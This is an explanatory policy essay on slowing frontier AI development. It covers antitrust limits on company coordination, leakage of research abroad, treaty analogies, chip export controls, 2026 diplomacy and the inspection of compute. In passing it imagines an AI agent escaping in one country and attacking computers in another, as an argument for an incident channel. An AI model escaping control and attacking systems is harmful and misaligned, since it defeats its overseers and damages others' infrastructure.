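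The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it applies to significantly more capable models and so restrains the leaders most. A company that wanted federal law to protect it would also normally ask for protection from state laws and lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both protections. The charge of capture is fair against a low, fixed threshold, but Congress could address it by copying California's revenue test. Anthropic may still have selfish reasons to want the rest of the plan, but that would not make the plan bad.

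### Why the companies cannot simply agree

*Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026) quotes Sacks telling Amodei in September to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Any company may slow down alone, but an agreement with rivals to do so could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

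An agreement among competitors to improve products more slowly closely resembles a limit on output, and a safety motive may not make it legal under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

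Customers sued four AI companies six days after Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers accuse the companies of a deal that makes paid subscriptions less valuable (SpaceXAI is the former xAI). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a government waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

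The case may well fail. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement, and US law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. Damages would also be hard to prove, because the companies did not visibly slow down. But a company that loses such a case pays three times the damages, so companies have a strong reason to avoid even useful conversations with each other.

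Antitrust law treats joint research more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to research ventures, and a venture that notifies the authorities risks paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. AI companies could probably use the Act to study together how to keep models under control. However, it generally does not protect promises to limit the research that each company does on its own, and a pact on pace would contain such promises. Bodies that write technical standards get similar treatment, but the companies that take part in them do not share the protection from triple damages.

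AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Narrower exemptions have more support. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a limited exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect joint work on security risks.

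The main danger of an exemption is that companies could use it to coordinate on other matters. People who meet to discuss the pace of research can easily go on to discuss launch dates and prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request "a ruse".

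Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan. The letter would only partly reassure companies, because it does not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

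If Congress or an agency sets the limit, the companies are obeying a rule instead of agreeing with each other, which removes most of the antitrust problem. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution because the leading developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives.

### The case against limits on pace

The most obvious drawback of limiting pace is that AI's benefits arrive later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his September essay mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a five-month delay would mean about 400,000 more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.005 percentage points. The objection is therefore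 strongest for people who think that delay does not reduce the danger or that the danger is minute. A cap on research compute also offsets some of this loss, because it frees chips to serve customers with existing models.

Governments may also misjudge the risk. If they wait for clear proof of danger, a limit may come too late to work, and if they set it too strictly, Westover notes, an adversary could build powerful AI first. A waiting period also treats harmless and dangerous models alike. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point and fears they will adopt a flawed method because nobody has worked out a good one. Leicht objects more strongly to a full pause, which might have to end when conditions are worse. Chips would also keep accumulating during a pause, so progress could be faster afterwards.

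Locking companies into their current ranking would also hurt customers. Trailing companies keep prices down by offering nearly equal models cheaply or for free, and a limit on their pace would delay those offers.

If the rule exempts followers, some research will move to them. Investors could fund a company just below the threshold, and researchers who disliked the limits could join it. The country would then be slowing the companies with the most evaluators and the best safety teams while less careful ones caught up. Regulators could lower the threshold in response, but each reduction would strengthen Sacks's complaint.

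The rule also doesn't bind companies abroad, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US has enough of a lead over China to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute.

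## Making limits hold across borders

A lead in compute gives the US time to slow down, but the lead shrinks if other countries don't slow down too. Suppose the US is nine months ahead of China and a new law halves the speed of American research. If Chinese companies keep their speed, they gain half a month on the Americans every month and catch up in a year and a half. If the limit has to last longer than that, other governments need to adopt it too.

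### What could move abroad

When one country taxes carbon, its steelmakers may move production to a country that doesn't, so the world's emissions fall by less than the taxing country's. Economists call this leakage. A national limit on AI could leak in a similar way if investors paid for research abroad, researchers emigrated or customers switched to foreign models.

Chinese developers already have willing investors. Roytburg noted that Z.AI raised $5 billion on the weekend of Amodei's September call. About a week earlier, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, cited a Bloomberg report that Z.AI's rival Moonshot AI was considering selling up to $5 billion in shares. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America were among the banks working on the sale.

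Talk of a slowdown probably caused neither sale. Moonshot's plans came before it, and a company can hardly prepare a $5 billion sale of shares and bonds in a weekend. The sums are small compared with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November. But the sales suggest that Western banks would help fund Chinese research if American companies had to slow down. Constantin argues that US export controls restricted China's access to chips but not to capital.

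Compute is harder to move between countries than money or researchers. Data centres take years to build and the US restricts who can buy the best chips, while a researcher can change countries in a few weeks.

If American developers slowed down, some of the companies trying to catch up would slow down too. Some Chinese developers have relied on distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one, and they can't distill a model that hasn't been built. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. How much the slowdown in China would offset the leakage depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which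 outsiders don't know.

### Why a government may refuse

President Trump objected to the September call mainly because of China. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said the US was ahead in AI and he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails were possible, but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures, but he also said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

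Governments face much the same choice as companies, with tax revenue and perhaps military strength at stake instead of profit. The US has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96 percent of the deaths in a global catastrophe, but it would still count far more of the harm than a company does. A government that took the danger seriously would therefore have a strong selfish reason to want a common limit.

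Trump's remark about things that won't happen suggests that he disagrees with Amodei about how large the danger is, as well as about China. If so, a better-designed treaty wouldn't persuade him, though a serious accident might. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left the industry in September, told interviewers that a mutual slowdown with China "should be easy" because people there face the same problems. He may be right if both governments are more afraid of the technology than of each other.

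Countries without a leading AI company give up little by accepting a limit, so their governments agree to one more readily. A few of these countries still matter a great deal because of their role in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that overcame this problem. It limited CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. From 1990 its members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. A country that stayed out therefore lost more customers and suppliers with each new member. The treaty took effect only once at least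 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC use had ratified it, so no country had to limit its CFCs alone.

Chemical companies could also switch to selling substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop these within about five years if rules created a market for them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and production of the banned chemicals fell by about 99 percent. UN-backed scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

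Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. Once enough countries had joined the treaty, each did better inside it than outside. The threat of restrictions worked so well that members rarely had to impose them.

CFCs were easier to limit than AI partly because the US had a reason to cut them alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites a US government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. A company in Gan's model has little reason to slow down alone. AI also has no substitute that gives a country the same military and economic lead with less risk.

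### How Basel set a minimum for rival banks

International banking rules are a closer match, because they bind companies that compete across borders. A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs its losses. More capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so a bank with little capital can undercut its rivals.

In the 1980s US regulators required banks to hold more capital, and American banks complained that Japanese banks operated with much less. The US and UK agreed on a common standard in January 1987. Foreign banks needed to do business in New York and London, so their governments had good reason to negotiate. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to companies, but only $4 million to lend the same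 amount in mortgages, which counted half as much.

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson and colleagues, 1999) reports that the average capital ratio at large banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. Jackson and colleagues couldn't rule out that investors' demands accounted for part of the increase. Banks also learned to take risks that the formula undercounted, and in the 2008 crisis many had far too little capital. AI companies could similarly get around a cap on research compute, since better algorithms let them make faster progress with the same chips.

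*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that the US wanted the Basel rules partly to shift some of the cost of regulation onto Japanese banks. A common rule can therefore begin with a powerful country that has already restrained its own companies and wants their competitors to face the same costs. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei proposes, American AI companies would have a reason to lobby for a global version of it.

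### Clubs and tipping points

The economist William Nordhaus turned the idea of penalizing outsiders into a general proposal in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no effective club lasts without a penalty, and the penalty has to be larger when members have to give up more. A tariff of a few percent brings in nearly every region at a carbon price of about $25 a tonne, but at $100 a tonne even a 10 percent tariff leaves many outside.

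In an invented example, four equal countries consider forming such a club, with a limit on AI that would cost each of them $50 billion a year in lost growth. Each country that obeys makes all four safer, which is worth $20 billion to each. If all four obey, each gains $80 billion and loses $50 billion. But a country that leaves saves $50 billion and gives up only the $20 billion it gained from its own compliance, so without a penalty all four leave.

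Now suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider $12 billion a year for every member.

| Other countries in the club | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 billion | $20 billion + $36 billion = $56 billion | Stay |
| 2 | $50 billion | $20 billion + $24 billion = $44 billion | Leave |
| 1 | $50 billion | $20 billion + $12 billion = $32 billion | Leave |

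When all four countries are members, none wants to leave. If one leaves, perhaps after an election, the other three each face a smaller penalty for leaving and do better by leaving too. The example omits the trade that members themselves lose by imposing restrictions. That loss makes the threat of restrictions less believable, especially when the outsider is a large customer.

### Chips as a lever

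Advanced chips look like the best equivalent of Nordhaus's tariff, because AI developers need them and the US and a few allies control the supply. The US has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how well such restrictions work.

Chinese companies soon found ways around the restrictions, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several of them. Its *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, American officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The rules also limited how fast chips could exchange data, but manufacturers could evade that limit by selling chips with adjustable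 speeds. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond the level the controls were meant to allow.

Renting chips abroad was even easier, and Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import them. For nearly twenty years, the US had not treated renting out computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that it could not have imported. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. In July 2026, Moonshot was accused of using restricted Nvidia hardware and improperly copying abilities from American models to build Kimi K3. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot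 dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that the allegations raised tension between the two countries.

The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill also needed to pass the Senate. In November the department issued a rule under its existing powers, which cover the transfer of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around earlier rules (BIS, 2026).

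Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works:

- Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to companies with a Chinese parent. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo.
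- "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the department's scale of processing performance. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing future supplies of chips.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for advanced chips too, though there is an exception for companies based in the US.

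An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800 on the department's scale, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A company could run a modest service on that many chips but could hardly train a frontier model.

The rule could slow Chinese developers significantly. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The extra six months or more would be at least twice the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants American companies to wait. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027.

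These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have adapted before. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company says the model matches others three or four times as large.

The chips are still available to other customers. Asian data centres have begun to look for American ones, The Business Times notes, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 percent in less than a month, though other things may have lowered it. If American companies take over the capacity, the rule will slow Chinese research and speed up American research.

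### What the chip rule lacks

The rule shows that a government can change another country's pace of development by restricting its access to chips. But it gives no country a reason to accept a safety limit, because it applies to Chinese companies however careful they are. Under the Montreal Protocol, any country could end the trade restrictions against it by joining and obeying the same limits as everyone else. To use chips in that way, the US would have to offer them to countries that accepted verified limits, and accept the limits itself.

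Substitutes also weaken this leverage. A Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips makes it easier to stay out of any agreement, whereas a substitute for CFCs made it cheaper to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Every restriction also gives Huawei and others more reason to develop such a chip. Sellers weaken the leverage too, because they lose money when the government restricts sales. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the US policy of allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives Chinese developers more high-end chips.

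Cloud access has an advantage over chip sales as a lever because a cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, while nobody can recall a chip after selling it. A Chinese developer that rented its chips from data centres that depend on American suppliers would risk losing access to them by breaking an agreement. By pushing such developers off foreign clouds now, the US may slow them in the short run but give up some influence over them later.

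Market access persuaded other governments in the Basel case, and the EU already uses it through its AI Act. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that by July, American politicians and companies were debating whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. A ban would work poorly on models that anyone can download, but it could still reduce their developers' income. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and those companies could refuse to host models that had not passed an independent safety check. As with chips, this would encourage caution only if Chinese models that passed the check could stay on sale.

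### What the diplomacy of 2026 requires

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the Washington meeting. In the seventh, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

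CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could be very useful if an AI agent escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the first country's government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. But neither side promised to cut back on any activity.

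In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These reports therefore do not show that China offered a strict treaty and the US refused it. Xi risked nothing by making a general appeal, particularly as he could expect Trump to turn it down.

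Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Even a binding agreement would restrict only how armies use AI, so companies could still develop it as fast as they like.

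Other governments have produced more detailed texts. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

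A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his office said would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain hopes to secure it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles in place before a British AI law. The drawback is that British companies will have no new domestic limits during the talks, which may fail.

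*Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter from AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter sets no limit, but governments would need such tools to enforce one.

| Text | What it requires | Direct effect on a company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| US–China understandings, September | Talks and an incident channel | None |
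| US–China understanding on military AI, November | Human involvement in military decisions | Little, and only on military sales |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | Small costs for companies that signed |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | None yet |
| UN appeal | Nothing yet | None yet |
| Employees' letter | Nothing; it asks for tools | None |
| US rule on remote access to chips | A licence to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Lost sales for chipmakers and data centres, slower releases for Chinese developers |

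The chip rule is the only text in the table likely to change a company's profit much, and one government wrote it to hold back another country's companies. The Manchester Compact has the best chance of also having a large effect on profits. If the G20 countries required an independent check before companies could sell AI models, careless companies would lose customers, much as weakly capitalized banks risked losing access to London and New York. Burnham has not proposed that condition, and the US is a member of the G20.

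### What inspectors would have to check

A limit holds only if each country can find out whether the others obey it. A ban on selling certain models is the easiest to check, because companies sell in public. Inspectors checking a cap on research compute need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are running. Inspectors checking a waiting period also need to know when a company finished a model and whether its researchers are already using it.

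Counting chips is feasible, since a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because of its size and cooling equipment. Finding out what the chips compute is much harder. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips match the logs.

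Random checks can work with small samples. If a company secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for a banned project, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the chips used for it. But inspectors can sample only from data centres they know about. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into laboratories whose secrets are worth billions, so the checks would have to reveal little beyond whether a company obeyed the limit.

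The Montreal Protocol had a great advantage here, because anyone can sample the air. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from South Korea and Japan, which did not require China's permission. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A better training algorithm leaves nothing comparable to measure outside the building where researchers developed it.

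That cheating also took years to discover, and inspectors would have to catch cheating on AI much faster. Suppose an agreement halves the speed of research and one country secretly continues at full speed. Each month it gains half a month on the others, so if inspectors need eight months to find out, it will have a four-month lead. The lead would grow faster if AI was already speeding up research.

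### How one cheat changes the choices of the rest

In the example of the four countries, trade restrictions can't deter a country that expects to cheat unnoticed. Cheating saves it $50 billion and costs it $20 billion in safety. It also risks $36 billion in penalties, but only if the others find out. The country gains by cheating unless it expects at least an 83 percent chance of being caught. Stronger penalties can partly make up for weaker inspections. If each of the other three countries imposed a penalty of $16 billion instead of $12 billion, a 63 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter cheating.

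Suspicion can do as much damage as cheating. If a country wrongly believes that another has secretly left the agreement, it may leave too, which gives the rest a real reason to follow. Inspections that prove a country innocent are therefore as valuable as those that catch a cheat. A country that obeys the limit benefits from letting inspectors in, even if it trusts all the other members.

Banking regulators recently faced a mild version of this problem. When the US fell behind in adopting the latest Basel rules, the UK postponed most of its version until 2027, and the EU delayed part of its version because it feared that European banks would lose business to American ones. No country had cheated, and the Basel Committee has no power to penalize a country for adopting the rules late. In the four-country club, a penalty of $16 billion per member would be enough to keep the other three in after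 one left.
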